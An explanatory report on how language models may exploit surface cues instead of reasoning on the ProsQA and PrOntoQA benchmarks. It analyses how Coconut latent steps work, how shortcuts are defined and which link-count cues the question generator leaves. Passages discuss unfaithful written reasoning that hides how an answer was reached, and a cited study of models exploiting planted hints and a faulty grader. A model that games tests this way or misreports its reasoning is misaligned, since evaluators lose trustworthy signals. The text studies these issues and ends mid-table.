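# Shortcut Reliance in Multi-Step Reasoning Benchmarks Such as ProsQA

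## ProsQA and the models tested on it

A multi-step reasoning benchmark is a set of test questions that a solver should be able to answer only by drawing several inferences in a row. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether language models can reason, but they usually grade only the final answer, which does not show how the model reached it. The model may have followed the intended inferences, or it may have learned in training to rely on some incidental feature of the questions that tends to go with the right answer.

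Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, described two ways a model could score well without reasoning. It could retrieve the answer from what it learned in pretraining, or it could exploit accidental correlations in the test. Invented words such as "lempus" mostly prevent retrieval, since the model has learned nothing about them, but the program that generates the questions can still introduce unintended correlations.

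Researchers have studied this problem most closely on ProsQA (short for "Proof with Search Question-Answering"). Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the benchmark in December 2024 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, along with Coconut, a method that trains a model to do its intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of written text.

### The Tom question as a graph

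One of the questions that Hao and colleagues print in full consists of 23 short statements, in no helpful order, followed by "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Some statements put a named individual in a category (Tom is a terpus), and the others put one category inside another (every terpus is a brimpus). Each holds in only one direction, so a brimpus need not be a terpus even if every terpus is a brimpus.

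The statements therefore form a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links. This one has 18 nodes, three of them individuals and fifteen of them categories:

| Node | Links to |
|---|---|
| Tom | terpus, dumpus |
| terpus | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus |
| gerpus | brimpus, lorpus |
| brimpus | lempus |
| fompus | yerpus |
| Alex | rempus |
| Davis | shumpus, fompus |
| shumpus | rempus, yimpus, timpus, boompus, rorpus |
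| rempus | rorpus |
| rorpus | scrompus, yimpus |
| yimpus | boompus |
| boompus | timpus |

The answer is lempus, and the solution supplied with the question runs Tom → terpus → brimpus → lempus. This is the *intended chain*, the sequence of inferences a solver is meant to follow from question to answer. A longer valid route passes through gerpus. No route leads from Tom to scrompus, because the only link into scrompus comes from rorpus, which traces back to Alex and Davis.

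Apart from its vocabulary, a ProsQA question is a standard computer science problem called graph reachability. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) states it formally: given all the links of a directed graph, a root node *r* and two candidate nodes *c*₁ and *c*₂, identify the one candidate that can be reached from *r*. This format limits what a score can show, because random guessing gets half the questions right on average and the answer does not have to include the path. A solver can work forward from Tom or backward from the two options, or it can rule out scrompus without establishing how Tom comes to be a lempus.

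A node's in-degree is the number of links that enter it, and its out-degree is the number that leave it. Terpus has in-degree 1 and out-degree 4, while brimpus has in-degree 2 and out-degree 1. A solver can find both counts by tallying how often a word appears on each side of a statement, without chaining any inferences. The counts would not help a solver choose between the options in the Tom question, because lempus and scrompus both have in-degree 1 and out-degree 0. This one example does not show whether the options are as evenly matched across the whole dataset.

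The textbook way to settle reachability is breadth-first search (BFS), which explores the graph level by level and keeps all current candidates open. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, write the levels, or frontiers, as follows: *F*₀ contains only the root, and *F*ₙ₊₁ contains every node that some node in *F*ₙ links to. For Tom this gives:

- *F*₀: Tom
- *F*₁: terpus, dumpus
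- *F*₂: fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus
- *F*₃: lempus, yerpus, and brimpus and lorpus again, by way of gerpus

Lempus is at the third level, so the search can stop there. A search that follows one path at a time may do worse, because if it starts with dumpus, it immediately reaches a dead end and has to backtrack.

Hao and colleagues generated 17,886 such questions for training, 300 for validation (choosing which saved version of a model to use) and 500 for the final test. A program builds each graph by adding nodes one at a time and linking them partly at random, and it shuffles the order of the two options. The average graph has 23 nodes and 36 links, so Tom's is fairly small. The shortest path from the individual to the correct category averages 3.8 links, so roughly nine in ten statements are not part of it. On average, 1.6 paths tie for the shortest.

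### PrOntoQA, the easier predecessor

ProsQA takes its nonsense vocabulary from PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's 2022 dataset. A PrOntoQA question also lists statements about categories, but the solver must decide whether a single claim, such as "Stella is not floral", is true or false. In the original design, the categories form a single line, each one inside the next, and a category may also have a property such as being floral. The solver starts from the individual's category and follows the line upward until it reaches the property in question. Saparov and He also insert a distractor, a statement that gives the opposite property to some unconnected category, so that a model cannot answer just by finding where the property is mentioned.

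The version that Hao and colleagues used has side branches, but in the Stella example every branch off the correct path ends within two links. The correct path takes six steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) report in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that this is true throughout that version. ProsQA's chains are mostly shorter, at three to six steps by their count. Hao and colleagues instead meant the added difficulty to come from ProsQA's graphs, which contain more branches that lead away from the answer, so that a solver has to plan.

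Earlier work gave a good reason to focus on planning. Saparov and He had tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two OpenAI models of the time, and found them good at single deductions, even about fictional categories. The models went wrong when several valid next steps were available and only some led to the goal, which happens often in ProsQA graphs.

### Answering at once, in writing, or in hidden states

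The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In every layer, attention lets each position use information from earlier positions. The top layer's vector at the last position is the hidden state *h*. An output layer with weights *W* converts it into a probability for every possible next token, softmax(*Wh*). The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

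A no-CoT model is trained only on questions and answers. Given the Tom question, it outputs "Tom is a lempus" directly, so any inference has to happen within its layers. Zhu and colleagues cite a result that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve reachability in general. But that result concerns graphs that can grow without bound, whereas ProsQA's graphs have a couple of dozen nodes and no intended chain longer than six links. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small transformer solving ProsQA by following the links without writing out intermediate steps.

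A chain-of-thought (CoT) model trains on questions with the intended chain written out before the answer. For Tom, it should produce three sentences, one per link, and then the conclusion. The model reads each sentence it has written before producing the next, so the written steps give it additional rounds of computation. They also force it to choose at every fork, and its first sentence has to name either terpus or dumpus. The training examples contain only the successful path and never show the model how to back out of a dead end. Hao and colleagues describe a case in which a CoT model reached a dead end and then wrote a link that was not in the question.

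A *latent step* replaces a written reasoning step. Instead of using the output layer and choosing a token, the model takes its hidden state *h* as the next input vector. Hao and colleagues call this a "continuous thought". One marker token begins the latent steps and another ends them, after which the model goes back to producing text. The number of latent steps is fixed in advance, at six for ProsQA. Each latent step depends on the one before, so the computation gets deeper with every step, as it does in written reasoning.

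This arrangement has some theoretical support. Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve reachability in *D* latent steps, where *D* is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. In their construction, a single vector holds a whole search frontier. For transformers with a fixed number of layers that use written steps, the best known guarantee requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training on ProsQA will find them.

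In standard Coconut, the latent steps come after the question rather than replacing it, so the model can still attend to all the original statements while it produces its answer. It can therefore answer without using the latent steps at all. Cheng and Zhang built a variant that prevents this by making the model answer from the latent steps alone.

### Coconut's training schedule

A model does not learn useful latent steps just from being allowed to take them, so Coconut starts from written reasoning and removes it bit by bit. After an initial period of ordinary CoT training come six stages, and each one replaces one more written step with a latent step, starting at the beginning of the chain. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, set out the timing epoch by epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training questions). Applied to the Tom question, the schedule looks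 like this:

| Stage | Epochs | Latent steps | Text the model must still produce for Tom | Questions with no written steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1–5 | 0 | Tom → terpus, terpus → brimpus, brimpus → lempus, answer | none |
| 1 | 6–10 | 1 | terpus → brimpus, brimpus → lempus, answer | none |
| 2 | 11–15 | 2 | brimpus → lempus, answer | none |
| 3 | 16–20 | 3 | answer | three-step chains |
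| 4 | 21–25 | 4 | answer | chains of up to four steps |
| 5 | 26–30 | 5 | answer | chains of up to five steps |
| 6 | 31–50 | 6 | answer | all |

Training scores the model only on the text that follows the latent steps, so no target requires the first latent step to represent "terpus". Hao and colleagues state that the method does not push a latent step to compress the sentence it replaced, only to help predict what comes later. In stages 1 and 2, this still constrains the latent steps on the Tom question, because the model has to write the rest of the chain and so must already have reached terpus or brimpus. That constraint disappears at epoch 16, when the right answer becomes the only target for the question, whatever the latent steps contain.

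The training schedule also complicates comparisons. A Coconut model has latent steps that a no-CoT model lacks, but it was also first trained on written chains that the no-CoT model never saw. If the Coconut model scores higher, either difference could be the cause.

### The pause-token control and CODI

The pause-token control separates the effect of Coconut's format and curriculum from the effect of its recurrence. It follows Coconut's schedule stage by stage, but wherever Coconut would feed back a hidden state, the control receives a vector that is learned in training and is the same for every question. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the control for this purpose. The additional positions still allow some extra computation, since each one passes through all the layers and can draw on the question, but the output of one step does not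 become the input of the next. If the control matches Coconut's score, that feedback was not needed to reach it.

In this report, "pause-token control" always means the version trained with Coconut's schedule. Other pause-token models skip that schedule. Hao and colleagues also trained a model on only questions and answers, with pause tokens in between, and Cheng and Zhang's pause-token model was also trained without written chains. Neither can be used to separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of the loop.

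CODI reaches latent reasoning without stages. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one network on two tasks at the same time. In the teacher task it learns to write out the chain and then the answer. In the student task it takes six latent steps and then answers. A third term in the training objective pulls the two together at a single point, the token just before the answer, by penalising the difference between the student's internal activations and the teacher's at every layer. The total loss is a weighted sum:

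*L* = α*L*(teacher) + β*L*(student) + γ*L*(distillation)

The idea is that the teacher's activations at that token encode the result of the written reasoning, so a student that matches them has learned the reasoning too. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small additional network before feeding it back.

Shen and colleagues tested CODI on arithmetic word problems but not on ProsQA. The ProsQA results for CODI come from later groups that adapted it, and their changes may have affected the results. In the arithmetic experiments, Shen and colleagues left the last written step out of the teacher's chain, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step and its activations would carry little reasoning. The ProsQA settings that Jin and colleagues list keep the last step, which names the answer.

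### The size of the models and the original claim

Most of the experiments use either the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, or Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion. Both are far smaller than the models that companies deploy. A few experiments use larger models. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) uses models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies Coconut's procedure to models of 7 to 8 billion, with one epoch per stage instead of the original five.

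The studies also differ in whether the models were pretrained. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, which had already learned to predict ordinary English. Cheng and Zhang trained four-layer networks from random weights on their own modified version of ProsQA. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did both, using a simplified version of the task for the networks they trained from scratch. Findings about pretrained models may not apply to models trained from scratch, or the reverse.

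Hao and colleagues reported that Coconut answered 97.0% of the ProsQA test questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for CoT. They attributed the advantage to a breadth-first search in the model's hidden states, in which a latent step can represent several possible next nodes at once, whereas a written step has to name one.

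## What counts as a shortcut

Several research groups have since disputed Hao and colleagues' explanation of that score, and some conclude that Coconut takes a "shortcut" instead. They use the word in different senses. It can mean that a model exploits a flaw in the data, or only that it answers without using its latent steps, in which case it may still work out the answer properly somewhere else.

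### A definition

A *surface cue* is a feature of the question that predicts the answer in the benchmark and that a solver can find without following the intended chain of reasoning. A *shortcut* is a learned rule for choosing an answer from surface cues, so it fails when the cues and the intended chain point to different answers.

In symbols, let *a*(*q*) be the right answer to a question *q*, and let φ(*q*) be some feature of the question. A shortcut has the form *g*(φ(*q*)), so nothing about the question affects the output except that feature. It also meets two conditions:

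- On benchmark questions, *g*(φ(*q*)) = *a*(*q*) more often than guessing would achieve.
- There are questions *q* and *q*′ in the benchmark's format, with chains no longer than the benchmark's, for which φ(*q*) = φ(*q*′) but *a*(*q*) ≠ *a*(*q*′).

The rule gives *q* and *q*′ the same answer, so it must get one of them wrong.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes the ProsQA question "Is Eva a boompus or gerpus?" The shortest chain runs Eva → zumpus → jompus → terpus → gerpus, so the answer is gerpus. Gerpus has one incoming link, while boompus has two, from storpus and Tom. A model that had learned the shortcut of picking the option with fewer incoming links would get this question right. If two statements swapped endings, so that every terpus was a boompus and every storpus was a gerpus, Eva's chain would end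 at boompus, but each option would have as many incoming links as before. The model would still answer gerpus, which would now be wrong.

A shortcut's accuracy is limited by how well its feature φ predicts the answer. The best possible accuracy for a rule based on φ is the average, over benchmark questions, of max *P*(*a* = *c* | φ), with the maximum taken over the options *c*. A cue that points to the right option 60% of the time cannot by itself explain a score of 97%.

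A trained network may weigh a cue against the result of a search, so reliance on a cue comes in degrees. To test for this reliance, Jin and colleagues edit the statements so that the other option becomes correct. A model that relies on a cue the edit left unchanged will keep its old answer. Cheng and Zhang instead change the link counts and leave the chain alone. A model that relies on the counts may then change its answer even though the correct answer is the same.

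### Where the definition comes from

The general idea of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts the rules a network might learn by how far they generalise. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, but fails on examples that differ systematically. The intended solution works on all of these. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, which a test set with the same layout could not have exposed, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

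Geirhos and colleagues admit that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". The intended solution is clearer in ProsQA than in most datasets because each question comes with its intended reasoning chain.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, gave the cue a statistical definition. In a competency problem, no single feature of the input carries any information about the answer. For a yes-or-no label *y* and a feature *x*ᵢ, such as the presence of the word "amazing" in a film review, this means *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5. They say that a dataset has an artifact wherever the observed proportion *p̂* differs significantly from 0.5, and they measure the difference with

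*z* = (*p̂* − 0.5) / √(0.25/*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples with the feature. If 52% of those examples share a label, *z* is 0.4 for 100 examples and about 12.6 for 100,000. A large dataset can therefore contain cues that are easy to detect and still too weak to raise a score much.

Gardner and colleagues mostly treat single words as the features, a choice they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters for ProsQA because a test of single words could miss a shortcut that reveals answers by comparing two link counts.

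A feature can also predict the answer legitimately. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), a reply to Gardner and colleagues, uses the example "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive reviews, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein is concerned with features that predict the answer even though changing the feature would not change the answer.

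The number of incoming links is a feature of this kind. Adding "Every storpus is a gerpus" to the Eva question gives gerpus another incoming link and doesn't change the answer. But adding "Every jompus is a boompus" both gives boompus another link and makes it a correct answer, because Eva is a jompus. A researcher therefore can't change only the cue without knowing which nodes Eva can reach. This fits Eisenstein's main conclusion that nobody can usefully define a spurious correlation without knowledge of the task.

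### Four statements that papers often merge

Claims about shortcuts in ProsQA usually involve one or more of the following:

- The data contain a cue.
- The model uses the cue.
- The model does not need its intermediate steps.
- The model does no multi-step inference.

Only the last of these says that the model does not reason, and none of the others implies it.

A cue that one model depends on may matter very little to another model trained on the same data. Cheng and Zhang found that right answers in their version of ProsQA tend to have fewer incoming links than wrong ones. They trained five kinds of model on the same data and tested them on *matched pairs*, two questions that are alike except for one controlled feature. Reversing which option had more incoming links strongly affected the no-CoT and pause-token models, but had much less effect on the two latent models. The CoT model hardly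 responded to this cue and relied instead on the link counts of the nodes directly after the root.

A model can also use both a local cue and search. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) analyzed a six-layer transformer that finds paths through trees of 16 nodes. Given a root and a goal, the model has to list the nodes on the path between them in order, so it must work out which branch contains the goal before it writes anything. They found that several consecutive layers each have an attention head that looks up a node's parent, which lets the model trace the path from the goal towards the root one level per layer, for up to five levels.

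To test this, they replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. For paths of up to five links, the model performed nearly as well as before, which is what we would expect if the head passes on that node. For longer paths, the model also climbs from several other nodes in parallel and joins the partial paths. When that is not enough, it checks whether the current node's children are leaves (nodes with out-degree 0) and makes an informed guess. Someone who found only this last mechanism might wrongly conclude that the model generally guesses from local features, when it does so only in some of the hardest cases.

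The same transformer searches before producing its first token, which shows that a model can make several inferences without writing out intermediate steps. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) tested much deeper problems with Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model. They trained it to give the next step of a proof immediately, on problems of gradually increasing *lookahead*, the number of breadth-first search levels a solver must explore to find the right next step. It reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. Their deepest problems are simpler in shape than a ProsQA graph, with one correct chain and one distractor chain, and accuracy alone does not rule out that the model used a cue left by the problem generator. Brinkmann and colleagues' result is better evidence on this point because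 they traced the search itself.

Larger models can also combine facts from memory without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models on invented facts to rule out memorised answers and shortcuts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. These tests may be hard partly because models have to recall the facts, whereas a ProsQA question supplies every fact needed.

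*Step bypass* means getting the answer without the intermediate steps, with or without a surface cue. It differs from having steps with no influence. Aswal and colleagues point out that a network often has several circuits that can produce the same behaviour, so it might use its latent steps when they are present but manage without them. One of their Coconut variants did better at arithmetic with its latent steps removed, so the steps had clearly been affecting its answers even though it did not need them. On ProsQA, they found no sign in further tests that latent steps carried the answer even when present.

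### Hard cases

A solver can search backward from an answer option, starting at gerpus and tracing incoming links through terpus, jompus and zumpus to Eva. This is not a shortcut, because the solver uses the same links as the intended chain, and if an edit redirects the chain, the answer changes.

Backward search could be considered a shortcut because it can be easier than the task the designers intended. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains why this is true for trees. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so going from the goal to the root involves no choices, whereas a solver starting at the root must know the backward path before it can choose the right branches. Hao and colleagues wanted ProsQA to require planning, and in a tree a backward solver would avoid most of it. But ProsQA graphs are not trees, so backward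 search can branch too. Terpus, for example, has two incoming links. If Coconut turned out to search backward, that would count against describing it as a breadth-first search from the root, but it would still be doing multi-step inference.

**Eliminating the wrong option.** Only storpus and Tom link to boompus, and only Tom links to storpus, so Eva cannot be a boompus. The format guarantees exactly one right option, so the answer is gerpus. This method takes less tracing than the intended four-link chain, but it is not a shortcut, because it gives the right answer to every question in the format.

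One could fairly call elimination a shortcut, because it relies on the guarantee that one of the two options is correct. If someone deleted "Every terpus is a gerpus", neither option would be correct, but a solver that only ruled out boompus would still answer gerpus. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether such questions belong to the task.

Elimination can also require no chaining. In Cheng and Zhang's version, the wrong option is sometimes a node with no links. A solver that notices this can answer immediately, and the inference is sound because no path can reach a node without incoming links. By the definition above, this is not a shortcut either, because the rule never fails. The question itself is flawed because it does not test what its designers intended.

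A model may be able to complete the search inside one forward pass. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and ProsQA's chains have three to six links. If the model follows one link per layer, as Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer does, it has enough layers to finish before it produces any output. This would count as step bypass but not as a shortcut.

Other researchers do call this a shortcut. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use "shortcut solution" for a Coconut model that finds the answer in a single forward pass and then copies it through its latent steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) give a similar formal definition in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton updates its state once for every input symbol, so it processes *T* symbols in *T* sequential steps. They call a network a shortcut if it reproduces the automaton exactly while its depth grows more slowly than *T*. For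 example, if each symbol either flips a switch or leaves it alone, one layer can work out whether the switch ends up changed by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd, without tracking the switch's position after each symbol. They also proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log *T*, by combining neighbouring updates in parallel.

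A shortcut in this sense is correct by definition, which is almost the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues meant by the word. The two meanings are closer in practice, because the networks Liu and colleagues trained did poorly on sequences of unfamiliar length. A one-pass search will likewise fail once a chain is too long for it, which might be enough to make it a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' criterion. But running out of layers on a 12-link chain doesn't cast doubt on a ProsQA score, whereas missing a four-link chain because the link counts favor the wrong answer does.

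A network that memorises every training question with its answer is not using a shortcut, because the feature φ is then the entire question, which cannot stay fixed while the answer changes. Memorising would not help with new graphs in the test set either. Geirhos and colleagues class such rules as overfitting.

Memorisation is clearly a way of answering without reasoning, but it is useful to distinguish it from a shortcut because the remedies differ. New questions from the same generator expose memorisation, but a shortcut still works on them. Partial memorisation can still produce a shortcut, for instance if a network learns that a certain pair of words usually goes with a certain answer and the pattern carries over to the test set.

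### How recent papers use the term

Cui and colleagues describe shortcut behaviour as "high accuracy without relying on latent reasoning", which is step bypass. Their evidence fits that description, since most of the methods they tested did about as well on ProsQA with no latent steps as with the full number. They suggest that ProsQA's simple and repetitive structure lets models exploit "surface-level cues", but they do not identify a cue or test for one. Models that searched the graph in a single pass would produce the same results.

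*Do Latent Tokens Think?* takes two results together as evidence of "pseudo-reasoning" in Coconut. Changing Coconut's latent steps had little effect on its answers, and models trained on data with planted cues came to depend on those cues. But the planted cues were in datasets other than ProsQA, so the second result shows that Coconut can learn a shortcut when one is available, not that it learned one on ProsQA. The paper's discussion of the latent steps also suggests that the base model probably does the reasoning directly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no reasoning.

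In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define shortcut reasoning in a way that is much closer to cue use. They gave models maths and coding problems with a hint, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number. In a subtler version, the answer appeared as the question's index number. They count a response as shortcut reasoning if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. They also trained models with a faulty grader that accepted any number divisible by 5. To identify shortcuts in that case, they fixed the grader instead of changing the question.

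This test shows that the hint made a difference, which step removal cannot do. It misses cases where a model uses the hint but could have solved the problem without it. It may also flag some cases where the model did not rely on the hint, because the maths problems were hard enough that a model might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The test is difficult to apply to ProsQA because every graph has link counts. A researcher can delete a hint such as a sentence about a professor, but can only balance or reverse link counts.

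### Shortcuts and unfaithful reasoning

Zhang and colleagues' definition also requires the model to write out a plausible line of reasoning that hides how it got the answer. Written reasoning is *unfaithful* when it does not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and this can happen with or without a shortcut. A model that wrote "gerpus has fewer incoming links, so Eva is a gerpus" would be taking a shortcut and reporting it faithfully. If a model instead searched the graph in its layers and then wrote out a correct chain that played no part in reaching the answer, it would be unfaithful without taking a shortcut.

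Cheng and Zhang's CoT model is a mixed case. Link counts influence which node it names first, and its final answer changes with that choice. The written steps may well be part of how it reaches the answer, but a reader couldn't learn from them why it took one branch over the other.

Latent steps produce no text that could mislead anyone, so Jin and colleagues ask instead whether predictions follow the required path and whether the latent states drive the answer. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. For example, if a model searched the graph in its first pass, its answers would follow every edit to the chain even though its latent states contributed nothing.

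The difference also affects how to interpret the main finding of Zhang and colleagues, that models taking shortcuts tend to become confident in their final answer early in the written reasoning. Early confidence helps identify shortcuts when researchers have planted a hint. On ProsQA, a model that completed its search in the first pass would be just as confident just as early, so early confidence alone would not show that a model took a shortcut.

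## Surface cues in ProsQA and PrOntoQA

A model can learn a shortcut on ProsQA only if the program that generates the questions leaves a cue in them. Hao and colleagues give pseudocode for that program, which includes two measures meant to prevent shortcuts. These measures deal with the most obvious cues, but others remain, and the pseudocode gives some idea of where they come from.

### How the program builds a graph

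The program starts with two unconnected nodes, numbered 0 and 1. Node 0 becomes the individual in the question, such as Tom. Node 1 is the start of a second family of nodes, which later supplies the wrong option. The program then adds nodes one at a time, in four steps:

1. It draws the number of incoming links from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. About 22% of draws give no links, 33% give one, 25% give two and the rest give more.
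2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 to decide which existing nodes can be parents. Up to 0.35, it leaves out node 1 and all of node 1's descendants. Between 0.35 and 0.7, it leaves out node 0 and all of node 0's descendants. Above 0.7, any node can be a parent.
3. It picks the parents at random, giving a node at depth *d* a weight of 1.5*d* + 1. A node three links down is therefore 5.5 times as likely to be picked as a starting node, which tends to make the chains longer.
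4. It labels the new node as a descendant of node 0, of node 1, of both or of neither, depending on the labels of its parents.

Once the graph is built, nodes without parents get people's names and the rest get invented category words. The right option is a leaf that descends only from node 0, and the wrong option is a leaf that descends only from node 1.

In the Tom graph, node 1 could be Davis or Alex. If it is Davis, Tom's family consists of terpus, dumpus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus and lempus, and Davis's consists of shumpus, rempus, rorpus, scrompus, yimpus, boompus and timpus. Fompus has a parent on each side, so it and its only child, yerpus, belong to both families. Yerpus is a leaf, but the program would not use it as an option.

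### The two safeguards

The two restricted ranges in step 2 are equally wide, so neither family tends to be larger. Hao and colleagues say this balance is meant "to prevent model shortcuts". If the family of the individual in question were usually larger, a model could do well by choosing the option that belonged to the bigger cluster of statements. The program also puts the two options in random order, so a model gains nothing by always naming the first.

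Although Hao and colleagues do not present it as a safeguard, choosing only leaves as options also prevents a solver from telling the options apart by their outgoing links, since both always have out-degree 0. But none of these measures controls the number of incoming links.

Other designers of graph-search data had noticed that link counts can reveal answers. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), released the same month as ProsQA, describes a generator whose basic graphs had an obvious cue, because only the start node had no incoming links and every other node had exactly one. The researchers added a chain of nodes leading into the start node, and extra nodes linked so that a few would have unusually many connections.

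### Incoming links of the two options

Cheng and Zhang say that the right option tends to have fewer incoming links because of the generation procedure their dataset inherited from ProsQA. They give the direction of the difference but not its size. They also say that superficial features predict the right option only about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the 50% refers only to features such as word choice and option order.

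Cheng and Zhang do not explain which part of the procedure causes the difference, so the following is inference. The pseudocode alone cannot produce it, because it treats the two families identically. Swapping the roles of nodes 0 and 1 would not change the probabilities at any step. The difference therefore probably arises when the program chooses the options, or in a step that the pseudocode omits.

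The number of links and the lengths of the chains both suggest such an omission. The average ProsQA graph has 23 nodes, so the program adds 21 to the original two. At an average of 1.5 incoming links each, the added nodes account for at most 31.5 links, but the published average is 36.0. By the pseudocode and its description, any leaf in Tom's family could be the right option, including dumpus, one link from Tom, and lorpus, two links away. Yet no ProsQA chain is shorter than three links. Random generation favours short paths, so Hao and colleagues must have imposed some minimum length.

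A minimum route length would favour right options with few incoming links, because each additional parent could provide a short route. For example, lorpus has two parents, terpus and gerpus. The route from Tom through gerpus has three links, which would be long enough, but the route through terpus has only two. Without the statement "Every terpus is a lorpus", lorpus would have one incoming link and would qualify as a right option.

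A minimum length for the intended chain does not restrict the wrong option, because no path leads to it from Tom. In Davis's family, the wrong option could be scrompus, which has one incoming link, or timpus, which has two. If the program had chosen timpus, a solver could have answered "Is Tom a lempus or timpus?" correctly by picking the option with fewer incoming links.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar problem in a task where a model decides whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Designers usually balance the unprovable statements by the depth of a backward search, but this leaves the depth of a forward search heavily skewed towards low values, so the complexity of the graph correlates with the answer. In both cases, a condition on path length can create a cue when it affects right and wrong answers differently.

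### Links at the first step

Cheng and Zhang also report that, among the nodes the individual links to directly, those that lead to the correct option tend to have fewer incoming links and more outgoing links than the others.

The number of outgoing links differs partly because a first step towards an answer at least three links away must have at least one, whereas a dead end such as dumpus has none. A node with many children also tends to have many descendants, so the program is more likely to choose one of them as the right option.

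The difference in incoming links probably has two causes, though this too is inference. The first is that the program keeps the two families separate. A node with a parent in each family belongs to both, as does everything below it, and the program never uses such a node as the right option. Each extra parent makes this overlap more likely. The second cause is the order in which the program adds nodes. The first node it adds can have at most two parents, because only two other nodes exist, and in 70% of cases only one of them is allowed. Early nodes also have the most time to gain children, so they tend to have few incoming links, many outgoing links and many descendants.

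This cue helps a solver choose a branch but does not identify the right option. Knowing that terpus is a better first step than dumpus helps in choosing between lempus and scrompus only if the solver then follows the links from terpus. The cue is most useful to a CoT model, which has to name a first step. This is consistent with the CoT model's reliance on the cue in Cheng and Zhang's tests.

### Which family an option belongs to

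The right option always belongs to one family and the wrong option to the other, so a solver could answer every question correctly by identifying each option's family. But identifying the family exactly requires tracing links back from an option, which is backward search or elimination rather than a shortcut.

The program keeps the families apart at least 70% of the time, so most links connect nodes of the same family. A solver could therefore approximate this with less computation by ignoring the direction of the links and choosing the option closer to the individual. Counted this way, lempus is three links from Tom, and scrompus is six, by way of terpus, fompus, Davis, shumpus and rorpus.

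This rule is a shortcut because it ignores the direction of the statements, which affects their meaning. Adding "Every scrompus is a dumpus" would put scrompus only two links from Tom without making Tom a scrompus. The rule also looks more reliable on ProsQA than it would be on reachability questions in general, because ProsQA never uses an option that descends from both starting nodes. For example, "Is Tom a yerpus or scrompus?" has a valid three-link answer, but the program would not generate it if Davis were node 1.

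Even the approximate version may be difficult for a small network to learn. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a reachability test in which each question contains a random tree and a copy of it with different node names. The right option is in the same tree as the starting node, and the wrong option is the corresponding node in the copy. Both options have the same depth and the same numbers of incoming and outgoing links, so these counts can't distinguish them. Knowing which tree an option belongs to is enough to answer the question, so the direction of the links doesn't matter.

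A two-layer model trained to answer immediately got 48.3% of 5,000 new questions right, slightly below chance. It answered its training questions almost perfectly, so it seems to have memorised them without learning to tell the trees apart. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 trained without reasoning steps scored 76.7% on ProsQA.

We would expect that gap if link counts help on ProsQA, but it is weak evidence. Gatmiry and colleagues trained a much shallower network from random weights, on graphs of 40 nodes with chains averaging 8.3 links. Any of these differences could also have lowered the score.

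### The most-children rule in PrOntoQA

PrOntoQA has a much stronger cue. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can answer every question in the version used for these experiments by starting at the individual and repeatedly moving to the child with the most children, until it reaches a node with the property in question. The solver can find that child by counting words, because its name appears in the question more often than the names of the other children.

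The rule works at all five forks in the Stella question from Hao and colleagues' paper. The table counts only categories as children, not properties such as "cold".

| Current node | Child on the correct path | Other child |
|---|---|---|
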